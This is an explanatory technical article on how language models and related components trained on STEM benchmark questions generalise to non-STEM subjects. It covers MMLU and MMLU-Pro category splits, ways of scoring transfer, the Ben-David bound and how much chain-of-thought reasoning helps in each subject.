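# Training on STEM questions and testing on non-STEM questions: how language models and their components generalise across subjects

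## Training on some subjects and testing on others

Cross-subject generalisation is the degree to which training a language model on questions from some subjects changes its performance on questions from others. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. To study this generalisation, researchers usually train a model on STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) questions and test it on non-STEM subjects such as law, history or philosophy. Studies differ on whether medicine, economics and psychology count as STEM.

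Researchers usually train on STEM subjects and test on others because STEM is where the good training material is. A mathematics problem often has a single number or expression as its answer, which a program can check. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, give this as the reason mathematics became the stand-in for reasoning in general. They also point out that people mostly use these models for things other than mathematics.

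All of these experiments start from a model that has already been pretrained, meaning that it has learned to predict text from a vast collection covering every subject in the test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) lists all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites among the usual pretraining material. So when a paper calls law questions "out of distribution" for a model trained on physics, the phrase applies only to the later and far smaller training set. A few thousand practice questions could hardly teach a subject anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small model of the time, on about 2,000 extra law questions, and it scored 32.8 percent on a four-option law test where guessing scores 25. Further pretraining on 1.6 million summaries of court cases, before the practice questions, raised the score only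 to 36.1 percent.

### The experiment step by step

A recent experiment from the chip company NVIDIA follows the usual design. In *LLM Router*, Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) built a router, a component that chooses which of several models should answer a question. For the training categories, they used 4,722 STEM questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions). They trained the router on a record of which of nine language models had answered each question correctly. They then tested it, without further training, on 3,503 questions from the held-out categories, the humanities and social sciences. The models it picked answered 88.15 percent of these questions correctly.

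For comparison, Varshney and colleagues trained the same kind of router on a broad set of questions that included the humanities and social sciences, and scored it on the same 3,503 questions. This in-domain reference reached 88.90 percent. They put the loss from STEM-only training at 0.74 points, or about 26 questions.

Freezing applies to the weights (the adjustable numbers inside a trained system) and also to settings such as thresholds, scaling factors and the length of training. A researcher who changes one of these settings after looking at the law results has in effect used the law questions for training. Varshney and colleagues fixed all such settings on training data before they scored any test question.

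Besides the subjects missing from the STEM-only set, the broad training set contained programming problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert-written questions. By the paper's standard split, it held about 12,300 questions, more than twice as many as the STEM-only set. Some of the 0.74 points may therefore come from the amount of training data rather than its subjects. A stricter comparison would train both routers on the same number of questions.

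Many studies train and test on separate datasets instead of splitting one benchmark. Huan and colleagues trained on collections of mathematics problems and tested on benchmarks for medicine, programming and conversation, among others. The training and test questions then differ in subject, style, source and form of answer. Any such difference counts as a distribution shift, and any of them could lower the score. Splitting one benchmark by category keeps more of these features the same. Varshney and colleagues call their split an "in-distribution category shift", although the router had trained on no humanities questions.

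### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Most of the category labels in this research come from two benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues published the older one, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), in 2020. Students gathered its 15,908 multiple-choice questions by hand from free sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing and graduate admission. Each question has four options and belongs to one of 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. The subjects fall under STEM, humanities, social sciences or "other". According to *MMLU*, a reference page from the research group Epoch AI, many of the questions require recalling facts, applying definitions or doing light reasoning.

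One of the international law questions concerns a human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It asks whether a state today may opt out of the way the treaty defines torture, by making what lawyers call a reservation. Option A allows this if the state's own legislation defines torture differently, and D allows it because states have a general right to make reservations. B and C both rule it out, B because the reservation would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and C because the definition agrees with customary international law. The marked answer is B. To choose between B and C, a candidate must know why the reservation is unacceptable.

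The first MMLU results included a test of transfer between datasets, though not between subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, which other researchers had trained on different question-answering datasets, without training it further. It scored 48.9 percent, while the much larger GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent. By 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o had reached 88.7 percent, close to the 89.8 percent that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for human experts, and the test could no longer separate the best models.

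Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro*, a harder successor to MMLU. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. They merged the 57 subjects into 14 categories, added new questions, mainly scientific ones, and had GPT-4-Turbo write extra wrong options, which human experts then reviewed. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, 83 percent of them with ten options and the rest with fewer, so random guessing would score a little over 10 percent. Chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its final answer, raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 1.5 on MMLU, so MMLU-Pro is the better place to look for effects of reasoning training.

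A physics question from MMLU-Pro describes a microwave oven that draws 2 amps from a 120-volt outlet and asks for the rate at which it uses energy. The ten options run from 10 to 480 watts. Power is voltage times current, so the answer is 240 watts, option A. Dividing instead of multiplying gives 60 watts, which is also an option.

Each question in the dataset has its category stored in a separate field, according to the description of the test data in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026). A researcher can therefore exclude law questions from a training set with a one-line filter. Two practical matters affect how useful the resulting scores are.

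The categories vary in size, from 1,351 questions in mathematics to 381 in history. For a score near 50 percent on *n* questions, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 1/√*n*, or about 5 percentage points for history and 8 for a sample of 150 questions. Comparing two systems on the same questions usually narrows the margin, but a one-point change in a single small category is still weak evidence.

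The prompt can also contain material from the held-out subject. Wang and colleagues' standard procedure puts five solved examples from the same discipline before each test question, so a model whose later training contained no law may still have five worked law problems in its prompt. Because "held-out" describes the training set, a careful study also reports what the prompt contained.

### What researchers train

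Researchers may test the language model itself, a system that checks its answers, or a system that predicts whether the model will answer correctly. When they train the model's own weights, they mostly use two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate worked answers. Each training example pairs a question with a written solution, and training adjusts the model's weights to make each successive token of that solution more probable. People can write the solutions, but now they often come from a stronger model. Huan and colleagues had Qwen3-32B solve a set of mathematics problems, discarded every solution with a wrong final answer, and trained the smaller Qwen3-14B-Base on the rest. This trains the smaller model to imitate the larger model's phrasing and layout as well as its mathematics.

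Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable answers requires final answers that a program can check, but no worked solutions. The model attempts each question several times, a program compares each final answer with the stored correct one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. Huan and colleagues used the same mathematics problems and starting model as in their SFT run, so the two runs differ mainly in training method. RL can also be used on multiple-choice law questions, but with four options a random guess is rewarded a quarter of the time.

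Other experiments leave the language model unchanged and train a separate component, such as a checker, or reward model. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish outcome reward models, whose training depends only on whether the final answer is correct, from process reward models, which give every step of a solution a score between 0 and 1. A language model writes many solutions to one question, and the checker's scores help decide which answer to return. Zeng and colleagues generated 128 solutions per question in all 14 MMLU-Pro categories and scored them with checkers trained only on mathematics.

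A predictor estimates the probability that a model's answer is correct. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) trained several in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. The simplest is a probe, a small network that takes as input a language model's activations (its internal numerical states) after the model has processed a question and a proposed answer. Training updates only the probe. A router such as NVIDIA's makes a similar estimate for several models at once, before any of them has answered.

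Checkers and predictors both estimate correctness. In practice, a checker works on the text of finished solutions and helps select one, while a predictor produces a confidence score that a person or program can act on. Researchers often evaluate predictors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

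Failure on law therefore means something different in each case. A model fine-tuned on mathematics may answer more law questions wrongly. A checker or predictor trained on mathematics leaves the model's law answers unchanged, but a poor checker selects badly among them, and a poor predictor leaves people unable to tell which to trust.

### Three measures of transfer

Researchers report the outcome in three ways, and papers do not always make clear which one supports a claim that a system "generalises".

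The change from the base model, which Huan and colleagues report, is the held-out score after training minus the same model's score before that training. A checker has no such earlier score, so Zeng and colleagues compare theirs with plain majority voting, which selects the most frequent answer among the solutions. The gap to the in-domain reference, which Varshney and colleagues report, is the held-out score minus the score the same system reaches when its training includes the held-out categories. The STEM–non-STEM gap is one trained system's score on non-STEM questions minus its score on STEM questions.

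An invented example shows how far apart these can be. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| System | STEM test questions | Non-STEM test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 58 |
| After training on STEM only | 64 | 64 |
| After training on all subjects (in-domain reference) | 63 | 75 |

On non-STEM questions, the STEM-only model scored 6 points higher than the base model, so training on science helped with law and history. It still scored 11 points below the in-domain reference, so leaving those subjects out of training lowered the score considerably. Training raised the STEM score by much more, 24 points. The model's STEM–non-STEM gap is zero because the base model was 18 points better at non-STEM questions, so the zero gap doesn't show perfect transfer.

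Now suppose the base model had scored 68 on non-STEM questions instead of 58. Training would then have lowered the score by 4 points, but the gap to the reference would still be 11 points and the STEM–non-STEM gap would still be zero. Neither gap depends on the base model's score, so neither can show that training made a model worse.

The change from the base model can also mislead, because some papers divide it by the starting score. On CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions, Huan and colleagues' RL model rose from 10.0 to 28.2 percent, a gain of 18.2 points but a relative gain of 182 percent. On MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, it rose from 67.7 to 74.0 percent, a relative gain of 9 percent. An average of these relative gains would mostly reflect CoQA, because its starting score was so low.

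The STEM–non-STEM gap is the easiest of the three to compute and the hardest to interpret, because it exists even without subject-specific training. In 2020, using only pretraining and a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 36.7 percent on MMLU's STEM subjects, 40.8 percent on the humanities and 50.4 percent on the social sciences. The size of the gap also depends on which subjects a study counts as non-STEM, since the humanities and social science scores differ by nearly ten points.

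## How questions are sorted into STEM and non-STEM

Researchers who use the subject labels in MMLU or MMLU-Pro must still decide which subjects count as STEM. Physics and history are easy to classify, but health, economics, psychology and business are not. In MMLU-Pro, those four categories contain 3,249 questions, compared with 1,981 in history, law and philosophy combined.

### MMLU's four groups

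*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) lists the number of test questions in each MMLU subject, 14,042 in all. Added up by official group, they come to:

| Group | Subjects | Test questions | Share | Largest subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 19 | 3,153 | 22.5% | Elementary mathematics (378) |
| Humanities | 13 | 4,705 | 33.5% | Professional law (1,534) |
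| Social sciences | 12 | 3,077 | 21.9% | Professional psychology (612) |
| Other | 13 | 3,107 | 22.1% | Miscellaneous (783) |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the humanities as disciplines that use qualitative analysis and analytic methods rather than scientific, empirical ones. Social science covers human behaviour and society. "Other" contains subjects that fit none of the three main groups, as well as subjects that did not have thousands of free questions available online.

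These definitions produce some odd placements. Law is in the humanities, and so is formal logic, which covers propositions and predicate logic. Logic fits the definition of the humanities because it isn't an empirical science, but neither is abstract algebra, which counts as STEM. Anatomy is in STEM, while clinical knowledge, college medicine, professional medicine, virology and medical genetics are under "Other", although the last two are no less biological than anatomy. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain the placement of individual subjects.

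The subjects also overlap in content. The topics listed for college medicine include sociology, and those for professional psychology include diagnosis and biology. If a model is trained on the official STEM group and tested on everything else, its training therefore covers anatomy and biology, and its test includes a good deal of medicine.

One way to avoid this is to drop "Other". Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) did so in *Thinking Inertia*, a study of whether models stop writing out their reasoning when told to, because the group's content is mixed. Dropping it removes more than a fifth of the questions, including every clinical subject. It also doesn't settle whether the social sciences or the humanities should stand for non-STEM. With its thinking mode switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 94.4 percent of STEM questions correctly, 92.3 percent in the social sciences and 83.5 percent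 in the humanities. Its STEM–non-STEM gap is therefore −2.1 points if non-STEM means social science and −10.9 if it means the humanities.

### MMLU-Pro's 14 categories

MMLU-Pro has no official STEM group. The columns below show where researchers usually put each category.

| Usually STEM | Placement varies | Usually non-STEM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (1,351) | Other (924) | Law (1,101) |
| Physics (1,299) | Economics (844) | Philosophy (499) |
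| Chemistry (1,132) | Health (818) | History (381) |
| Engineering (969) | Psychology (798) | |
| Biology (717) | Business (789) | |
| Computer science (410) | | |
| **Total: 5,878** | **Total: 4,173** | **Total: 1,981** |

Wang and colleagues merged MMLU's subjects to concentrate on key areas and reduce redundancy. They also published how many old questions each new category started with, and matching those figures to the subject counts shows where most subjects went. The new philosophy category started with 2,012 questions, exactly the total for the old subjects of philosophy, formal logic, logical fallacies, moral disputes, moral scenarios and world religions, so formal logic is still on the non-STEM side. Biology started with 454, exactly the total for college and high-school biology, so anatomy is no longer with biology and almost certainly moved to health.

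The "Other" category covers different subjects in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU. MMLU-Pro moves medicine, marketing and management to separate categories but keeps accounting in "Other". By elimination, most of what it adds to "Other" is politics, geography and sociology. Dropping "Other" therefore removes medicine from MMLU, but removes most of the social science other than economics and psychology from MMLU-Pro.

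Only 174 of MMLU's business questions passed the first filter, but the finished business category has 789, so at least 615 of them (78 percent) must come from the newly added sources, chiefly a website of solved STEM problems. By the same reasoning, at least 377 of the 844 economics questions are new. Health, law, history, philosophy and "Other" come entirely from MMLU, so business is closer to STEM than health is, judging by where their questions came from.

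Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, classed business, economics, health and psychology as non-STEM, along with history, law and philosophy, and kept "Other" separate. They measured how much a model's internal states change while it writes an answer, and whether this differs between correct and incorrect answers. They split the subjects this way because, they say, STEM subjects demand multi-step reasoning, while the others rely more on knowledge. They don't justify where they put each subject, and their choice would be hard to defend for business. They also plot the result for each subject separately, so a reader who disagrees about business can leave it out.

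### Medicine

*SuperGPQA* (2025), a benchmark of 26,529 graduate-level questions, by contrast counts medicine as STEM. It sorts questions into 13 disciplines, 72 fields and 285 subfields, with at least 50 questions in each subfield. The paper describes the benchmark as concentrated in STEM, which makes up 77.2 percent of the questions if medicine (2,755 questions) is counted with science (9,838) and engineering (7,892). Without medicine the share would be 66.8 percent. The paper gives no reason for including medicine, and it does not count agriculture as STEM, although agriculture is also an applied science.

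The same paper reports how many questions in each discipline require calculation:

| Discipline | Questions | Requiring calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 9,838 | 66.3% |
| Engineering | 7,892 | 55.4% |
| Economics | 873 | 20.5% |
| Management | 501 | 3.8% |
| Medicine | 2,755 | 3.3% |
| History | 674 | 1.0% |
| Law | 656 | 0.5% |

By this measure, medicine is much closer to history than to science, and economics has a stronger claim to be STEM. By content, medicine has the stronger claim, because it shares much of its material with biology and chemistry. Where to place medicine therefore depends on the purpose of the experiment. It belongs in the test set if the experiment is meant to test whether practice at calculation helps in other subjects. If the aim is to test whether scientific knowledge carries over to unrelated subjects, medicine is too close to science, and a careful researcher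 would leave it out of the test set or report it separately.

### How a few subjects dominate a group score

Two studies that use the same groups can still differ in how they average the scores. If subject *i* has *nᵢ* questions and a score of *sᵢ*, the question average is Σ*nᵢsᵢ* / Σ*nᵢ*, which weights each subject by its number of questions. The subject average weights all *k* subjects equally and is Σ*sᵢ* / *k*.

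In MMLU's humanities group, the question average and the subject average can differ widely. Two of the group's 13 subjects contain 52 percent of its 4,705 questions. These are professional law, with 1,534 questions, and moral scenarios, with 895 questions that ask for common moral judgements about everyday situations. A model that scores 50 percent on these two subjects and 80 percent on each of the other eleven would have a question average of 64.5 percent and a subject average of 75.4 percent.

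The two averages also differ in how much they change after training. If training on science problems raised this model's law and moral scenarios scores by 10 points each and left its other scores unchanged, the question average would rise by 5.2 points and the subject average by 1.5. A reader of the question average might conclude that science training helps with the humanities, even though the history, philosophy and religion scores had not changed.

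The example is invented, but the two subjects really are unusual. Hendrycks and colleagues found in 2020 that nine of GPT-3's ten weakest subjects were STEM subjects involving mathematics or calculation. They also singled out professional law and moral scenarios as verbal subjects with especially low scores.

A subject average gives small subjects the same weight as large ones, even though their scores are less precise. Jurisprudence has 108 questions, so a score near 50 percent has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, compared with less than 3 for professional law. The safest practice is to publish the score and size of every subject, so that readers can calculate the average over subjects or over questions.

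MMLU-Pro reduces the problem but does not remove it. Filtering and expert review cut its philosophy category, which had come to include moral scenarios, from 2,012 questions to 499. Law kept 1,101 questions, 56 percent of the total for history, law and philosophy.

### One set of scores, several gaps

Wang and colleagues reported scores for six of the 14 categories in their 2024 paper: mathematics, physics, engineering, history, law and psychology. Of these, only psychology's placement is disputed. Furuya and Tanimura count it as non-STEM, but a researcher could also count it as STEM because it is an experimental science, or leave it out as ambiguous.

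GPT-4o scored 76.1 percent in mathematics, 74.7 in physics, 55.0 in engineering, 70.1 in history, 51.0 in law and 79.2 in psychology. GPT-4-Turbo scored 62.8 percent in mathematics, 61.0 in physics, 35.9 in engineering, 67.7 in history, 51.2 in law and 78.3 in psychology. The table gives each model's gap between STEM and non-STEM scores in percentage points, which is negative where the model did better on STEM.

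| Treatment of psychology | GPT-4o, question average | GPT-4o, category average | GPT-4-Turbo, question average | GPT-4-Turbo, category average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-STEM | −5.9 | −1.8 | +8.5 | +12.5 |
| Left out | −14.0 | −8.1 | +0.5 | +6.2 |
| STEM | −15.7 | −10.7 | −3.7 | −0.1 |

GPT-4o is better at STEM in every cell, but the margin ranges from 2 to 16 points. GPT-4-Turbo looks clearly better at non-STEM subjects when psychology is one of them, but slightly better at STEM when psychology counts as STEM. Psychology was the highest-scoring of the six categories for both models, so it raises the score of whichever group includes it.

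The placement of health, economics and business matters in the same way. In Furuya and Tanimura's split, non-STEM holds 5,230 questions, of which 16 percent are in health and 47 percent are in health, economics and business together. Moving categories out of non-STEM changes its score by their share of the questions times the difference between their score and the score of the remaining categories. Suppose a model scored 10 points higher on health, economics and business than on the other four categories. Moving only health to STEM, as SuperGPQA would, would lower the non-STEM score by about 1 point, and moving all three would lower it by 4.7. The STEM score may also change.

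Everything above concerns a choice made when scoring one fixed model. In a training experiment, counting a category as STEM also puts it in the training set. Two papers that both report training on STEM and testing on non-STEM may therefore have trained different models and tested them on different questions. Researchers who train only on mathematics avoid this problem in training, but they still have to decide which test subjects to average together.

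### Other ways to divide the questions

Some researchers keep a benchmark's subject labels but regroup them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) sorted MMLU's subjects into eight fields in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, a study of when models reason their way to an answer and when they recall it. The table compares their placement of the disputed subjects with the official one.

| Subject | Official MMLU group | Field in *Reasoning or Retrieval?* |
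|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | Humanities | Mathematics and logic |
| Law | Humanities | Society |
| Moral scenarios | Humanities | Society |
| Anatomy | STEM | Health |
| Clinical subjects | Other | Health |
| Virology, nutrition | Other | Life sciences |
| Psychology | Social sciences | Health |
| Economics | Social sciences | Business and economics |

Formal logic moves to mathematics and anatomy to medicine, which fixes two of the oddities in the official groups. But the new humanities field is a different test, which keeps only 30 percent of the official group's questions. It has 1,610 questions, mainly on history, philosophy, religion and geography. Wang, Li and colleagues say they regrouped the subjects to allow analysis by field, but they don't explain individual placements. Their list omits the miscellaneous subject. They say each field has about 2,000 questions, but by MMLU's test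 counts, computing has 412 and society has 3,953.

Using an outside classification leaves the experimenter less choice in how to sort questions. In *The WoW*, Sun, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a training collection around 9 domains and 55 subjects that follow China's national standard for academic disciplines. They found that even one publisher's catalogue covered dozens of subjects, so sorting questions by source is a poor substitute for sorting by subject.

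Another approach ignores the benchmark's labels and classifies each question separately. The simplest version is a keyword rule, which might assign any question containing "velocity" or "enzyme" to STEM. Such rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but many words belong to several subjects. For example, "force" appears in mechanics and also in MMLU's international law questions, which cover the use of force between states. Clustering depends less on single words. A program converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and then groups questions with similar embeddings. The researcher still has to decide which clusters are STEM, and a cluster may form around a shared question format instead of a subject.

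A trained classifier can also sort questions, using categories fixed in advance. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters that labels each question by subject and by the skill it requires. It got the subject right for 87.1 percent of questions with known labels. By its labels, 65.1 percent of the questions in a set of English benchmarks fell outside the benchmarks' stated subjects. It also classed more than half of MMLU as humanities and social science but 76.1 percent of the Korean counterpart, KMMLU, as STEM, so a model's scores on the two may differ because of the subjects as well as the language. An error rate of about one in eight is tolerable for describing a benchmark but more of a problem for an experiment with held-out categories, because some law questions could end up in a training set that is supposed to contain none.

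Researchers can also sort questions by how much reasoning they require. Wang and colleagues describe mathematics, physics and engineering as reasoning-focused, and history, law and psychology as knowledge-heavy, though they attribute low law scores partly to the legal reasoning that the questions require. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, instead class MMLU's STEM, humanities and social science groups all as "knowledge" and reserve "reasoning" for benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They don't justify this grouping, but it is consistent with the small benefit that written reasoning brings on MMLU. Whether a question is STEM is therefore an unreliable indicator of whether it requires reasoning, especially on MMLU. The classifier in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* labels skill separately from subject,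 with 96.7 percent accuracy, which would let researchers compare reasoning questions in law with reasoning questions in physics.

The last method needs no boundary between STEM and non-STEM, so nobody has to decide whether economics is a science. The researcher trains on 13 of the 14 categories, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each category. This requires 14 training runs and is a milder test, since a system tested on economics has still been trained on business and mathematics. Leaving out one subject is a smaller shift than leaving out every non-STEM subject at once.

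## How STEM and non-STEM questions differ

Replacing physics questions with law questions changes the subject matter, but it may also change the need for calculation, the number of reasoning steps, the reliance on recalled facts, the length of the question and the certainty of the answer key.

### Changed questions and changed rules

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. In a covariate shift, the questions change but the rule that links a question to its correct answer stays the same. An example is training a system on short sums and testing it on long ones, because the rules of addition are the same for both. In a concept shift, the rule changes, so the same question can have a different correct answer.

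For the language model itself, moving from physics to law is mostly a covariate shift. Law adds some concept shift where a question leaves out something that the answer depends on. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) found that MMLU's professional law and accounting questions assume American rules without mentioning it. The same question could have a different answer in England, or in America after a change in the law, whereas a physics rule such as power equals voltage times current is the same everywhere.

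Concept shift is a greater danger for checkers and confidence estimators, which rely on signs that an answer is correct. An estimator trained on mathematics might learn that long answers are usually wrong. If long answers in law are usually right, the estimator will misjudge them, even if their lengths fall within the range in its training data.

### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how badly a yes-or-no classifier can do on new data. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, it is:

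ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + λ

Here *h* is the trained rule, *S* is the source (the STEM questions) and *T* is the target (the non-STEM questions). The left side is the rule's error rate on the target, and ε_S(*h*) is its error rate on the source, which anyone with a STEM test set can estimate.

The divergence *d*(*S*, *T*) is the term in the bound that accounts for covariate shift. It measures how different the two sets of questions are for the family of rules that training could produce. Any two rules from the family disagree with each other at some rate on STEM questions and at some rate on non-STEM questions. The largest difference between those two rates, over all pairs of rules, is ½*d*. The value of ½*d* lies between 0 and 1, and calculating it needs no answer key because the rules are compared only with each other.

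The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint rule, meaning the lowest total of source and target error that any single rule in the family can reach. It is small if one rule can judge both physics and law answers well. Concept shift can make it large, because every rule that works for physics may then fail for law, and more physics data will not help in that case.

Suppose a checker misjudges 10 percent of STEM answers, ½*d* is 0.2 and λ is 0.05. Its error rate on non-STEM answers is then at most 35 percent, though it could be lower.

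Researchers can't usefully calculate these numbers for a language model. The family contains every rule that some setting of the model's billions of weights could produce. It almost certainly includes two rules that agree on nearly every physics question and disagree on nearly every law question. That puts ½*d* close to 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100 percent. Computing λ would require searching the whole family using the non-STEM answer key, and a researcher who has that key can score the model directly.

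The bound fits a small probe better because the probe has a much simpler family of rules and makes a yes-or-no judgement ("correct or incorrect"). But researchers must estimate the divergence from a limited number of questions, so Ben-David and colleagues add a term for the sampling error. For a linear probe on 4,096 activations, with 5,000 STEM and 5,000 non-STEM questions, that term alone is about 15. Error rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in this case.

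The bound also covers every rule in the family, including absurd ones. A pretrained model has already read a lot of law, which makes most of the absurd rules unlikely, but the formula has no term for this. In practice, the bound is useful as a reminder that low STEM error guarantees little about non-STEM error unless the two groups of questions are similar and one rule can work well on both.

### The need for calculation

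Researchers often test whether writing out the reasoning helps in a subject by scoring a model with and without chain of thought. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 such comparisons from 110 papers. On average, chain of thought added 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, it raised the average score only from 56.1 to 56.8 percent.

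Sprague and colleagues also ran 14 models on 20 datasets. They divided MMLU's questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, and the group with an equals sign accounted for up to 95 percent of the total gain. The test is crude, since a question counts as mathematical whenever a model writes an equation. But it doesn't depend on subject labels, so the result suggests that the gain comes from calculation rather than from science in general.

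In one study of why chain of thought helps, models wrote a plan for each problem as a short program or a set of logical formulas. The model then answered directly from the plan, the model worked through the plan in writing, or a computer program solved it. For many models and datasets, having a plan produced less than half of the gain. Working through the plan helped more, and the computer program did best in most cases. Chain of thought therefore seems to help mainly with carrying out calculations, which most law and history questions don't require.

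Newer tests mostly give the same result, with one important exception. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) gave 15 models the MMLU questions twice, once requiring a quick answer of a single letter and once a slow answer after reasoning at length. The table shows the slow score minus the quick score, in percentage points. The middle column shows the average for the ten models with at least seven billion parameters, and the last column shows the result for QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length.

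| Field | All 15 models | Ten larger models | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +19.0 | +20.6 | +22.7 |
| Physics | +11.5 | +12.9 | +16.9 |
| Chemistry | +8.6 | +10.5 | +12.6 |
| Economics and business | +2.3 | +3.5 | +6.1 |
| Philosophy | +1.8 | +3.6 | +19.7 |
| Biology and medicine | +0.5 | +1.1 | +4.6 |
| Engineering | −0.2 | +1.8 | +6.7 |
| Law | −0.9 | +0.7 | +10.5 |
| History | −1.4 | −0.2 | +4.1 |
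| Political science | −3.0 | −1.3 | −1.5 |

Yang and colleagues explain each figure as the share of questions where reasoning corrected a wrong answer, minus the share where it made a right one wrong. For Llama 70B, reasoning corrected 7.2 percent of all answers and made 5.9 percent wrong, a net gain of only 1.3 points. The smallest models lose far more correct answers this way, and Llama 1B lost 53 percent of its correct quick answers. These losses are why the average for law is negative across all 15 models but slightly positive for the larger ten.

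QwQ-32B is the exception, gaining more than 10 points in law. It is only one model, and being told to reply with a single letter may have lowered its scores for quick answers, since it normally reasons first. Its gain in philosophy is also hard to interpret, because moral scenarios make up nearly half of the philosophy questions. Sprague and colleagues point out that each of these questions requires two separate judgements, which the model must then combine. Even so, its gain in law is a reason not to assume that reasoning cannot help there.

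Individual subjects show more clearly that the gains follow calculation. These are Llama 70B's scores, in percent:

| Subject | Official MMLU group | Quick | Slow | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | STEM | 56 | 83 | +27 |
| College physics | STEM | 64 | 82 | +18 |
| Professional accounting | Other | 64 | 77 | +13 |
| Formal logic | Humanities | 63 | 67 | +4 |
| Electrical engineering | STEM | 77 | 77 | 0 |
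| Professional medicine | Other | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| Anatomy | STEM | 81 | 80 | −1 |
| Professional law | Humanities | 68 | 66 | −2 |
| High-school US history | Humanities | 94 | 90 | −4 |
| Astronomy | STEM | 93 | 89 | −4 |

Accounting's 13-point change is larger than the margin of error, but the small changes are within it. Accounting questions behave like physics questions, while anatomy and astronomy questions behave like history questions.

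NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on its language model of that name, describes an independent test on a sample of MMLU with 100 questions per subject. NVIDIA scored an early version of the model with and without written reasoning. Reasoning added 12.8 points in STEM, 0.8 in the humanities, 1.1 in the social sciences and 2.5 in "Other". Accounting, one of the 13 subjects in "Other", rose from 64 to 77 and supplied 13 of that category's 33 extra correct answers. NVIDIA attributes the rise to the amount of calculation in accounting.

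The same table shows that the gain depends on the model as well as the questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base gained only 3.0 points in STEM because it already scored 81.1 percent without written reasoning, compared with 74.4 percent for NVIDIA's model.

A prompt that asks for reflection can also lower scores. *Small Models Think Better When They Reflect Polycontexturally* tested such a prompt with GPT-4o mini on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions.

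That 2026 paper reports that accuracy rose from 27.0 to 42.7 percent in mathematics and fell from 34.5 to 28.0 percent in law. The rise in mathematics is far larger than chance would explain. In law, the model got 34 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 16 right that it had previously got wrong. The fall could still be due to chance, given how many subjects the paper compares.

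These comparisons need a baseline without reasoning, but Lei and colleagues found that models can still reason in their answers when their thinking mode is switched off. Four models wrote out some reasoning in 60 to 86 percent of their answers to MMLU's STEM questions. Qwen3-32B did so in 60 percent of its STEM answers but only 4 percent of its humanities answers. A study that only switches thinking off may therefore underestimate how much reasoning helps on STEM questions. Instructing models to answer without any reasoning is safer, as it cut the average share of multiple-choice answers containing reasoning from 46 to 5 percent across models.

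### Reasoning steps, recalled facts and question length

Many law questions require finding the rule, checking for exceptions and applying both to the facts. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) treats law as multi-step reasoning of this kind, and describes the value of chain of thought in law as unclear.

Written reasoning does not help with every question that takes several steps. Sprague and colleagues found no overall gain on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require linking several facts. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) compares 29 models and reports a median gain of at least 50 points on GSM8K's school mathematics, but less than 4 on HotpotQA, which also requires linking facts. A model that knows the facts can apparently link two or three of them without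 writing anything down, but multiplying several numbers that way is harder.

The length of a model's reasoning gives a rough idea of how many steps it takes. *When2Think* (2026) reports the average number of tokens for hard questions in 13 disciplines:

| Discipline | Tokens | Discipline | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 10,765 | History | 2,202 |
| Physics | 7,872 | Economics | 1,913 |
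| Chemistry | 7,496 | Law | 1,827 |
| Business | 6,084 | Philosophy | 1,764 |
| Mathematics | 5,379 | Health | 1,719 |
| Computer science | 4,851 | Psychology | 1,338 |
| Biology | 4,267 | | |

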